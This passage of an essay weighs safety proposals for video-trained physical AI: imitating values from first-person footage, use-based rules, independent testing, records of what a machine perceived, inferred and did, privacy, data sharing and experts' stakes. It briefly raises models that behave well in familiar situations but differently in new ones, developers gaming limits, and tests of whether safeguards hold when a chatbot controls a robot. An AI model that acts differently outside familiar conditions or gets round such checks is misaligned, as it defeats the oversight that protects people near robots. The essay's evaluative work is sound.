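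The safety case assumes that a model which copies what people do will also copy why they do it. The proposal acknowledges that video doesn't record thoughts, and that a model could match someone's behaviour in familiar situations but act differently in new ones. It argues that five years of footage would make this unlikely. One reason for doubt is that a network can predict a driver's braking almost perfectly from the brake light on the dashboard, which is an effect of braking and not its cause. The limit on the model's intelligence is also easy to get around, because developers could run thousands of copies at once or train the model further by trial and error, as they do with language models.

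So far, companies have collected a different kind of first-person video. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* contains 100,405 hours of manual labour at 30 frames a second, without sound. It averages seven hours per worker, compared with 25,550 hours per volunteer in the proposal. A robot can learn how people use their hands from footage like this, but the footage contains very little about their values.

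### Policy choices

Zhang and colleagues recommend rules that become stricter as a system gets closer to safety-critical decisions or physical action. They argue that developers could easily game or outgrow limits based on whether a model is a renderer, a simulator or a planner. The same model might design a film set and guide a forklift, so rules based on use make more sense than rules based on model type or training compute alone. But use-based rules wouldn't restrain people who ignore them, such as someone who downloads an open model to build a weapon, and an accident in a developer's laboratory could happen before any approved use begins. Developers should therefore also test for dangerous capabilities before they release a model's weights.

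Independent testing has the strongest support. Zhang and colleagues want outsiders to choose the test conditions as well as run the tests, so that a vendor can't avoid its product's weak spots. In Stanford HAI's interview, Amy Zegart, who co-wrote the brief, recommends that federal purchases require independent tests and simulator access as standard conditions. Common tasks can need only modest testing. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts without a failure, which ten robots doing two-minute tasks could finish in 100 hours. Rare hazards are much harder to test because each attempt has to include the hazard.

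The brief also calls for time-stamped records of what a machine perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. These records would help investigators assign blame after an accident. But a latent planner's inferred state is a list of numbers, so the law would also have to require a tested way to interpret them.

On privacy, Zhang and colleagues would let developers collect broadly while they build a simulator, then require them to delete raw recordings they don't need for validation. This is practical, but a developer could keep everything by never declaring the simulator finished. A fixed deadline would prevent this. Deletion also doesn't remove what the model has learned, and police can misuse much simpler systems, so limits on collection and searches matter too.

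Sharing data involves a harder trade-off. The brief recommends public pools of robot recordings so that universities, startups and public agencies can compete with a few large firms. But the same recordings could help hostile groups turn a video model into a system that plans actions. Household and warehouse recordings seem worth sharing, since similar data is already public and independent testers need it. Recordings of fast drone flight or pursuit deserve a separate review.

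### What expert judgement can settle

Expert arguments are most useful when they identify a mechanism that others can check. Anyone can try to write the guardrail function that Byrnes says nobody knows how to write, or test whether a safeguard still works when a chatbot controls a robot. An expert's overall level of worry is much weaker evidence. LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for work in the same field, but Forlini reports that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

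Experts also make poor forecasts about their own subjects. LeCun worked on video prediction for at least ten years, hoping it would teach machines how the world works, and was surprised when simple prediction succeeded with text first. That should lower confidence in any forecast of when capable video-trained AI will arrive, including predictions that it will be soon.

Most of these experts have something to gain. AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to build the systems that LeCun recommends, and the Physical AI Safety Institute is asking for donations. Stanford HAI discloses funding from Nvidia and Google, and Li co-founded World Labs. These interests are a reason to prefer claims that outsiders can test, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

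Experiments could test some of these disagreements fairly soon. AMI Labs could publish a guardrail function and pay outsiders for every harmful plan that the function scores as safe. The Physical AI Safety Institute could give a model the same harmful requests in text and through a robot, then compare how often it refuses. Researchers could measure what dense video adds to a language agent by letting the agent direct two robot controllers that differ only in their video training, and offering it a human helper in a third condition.
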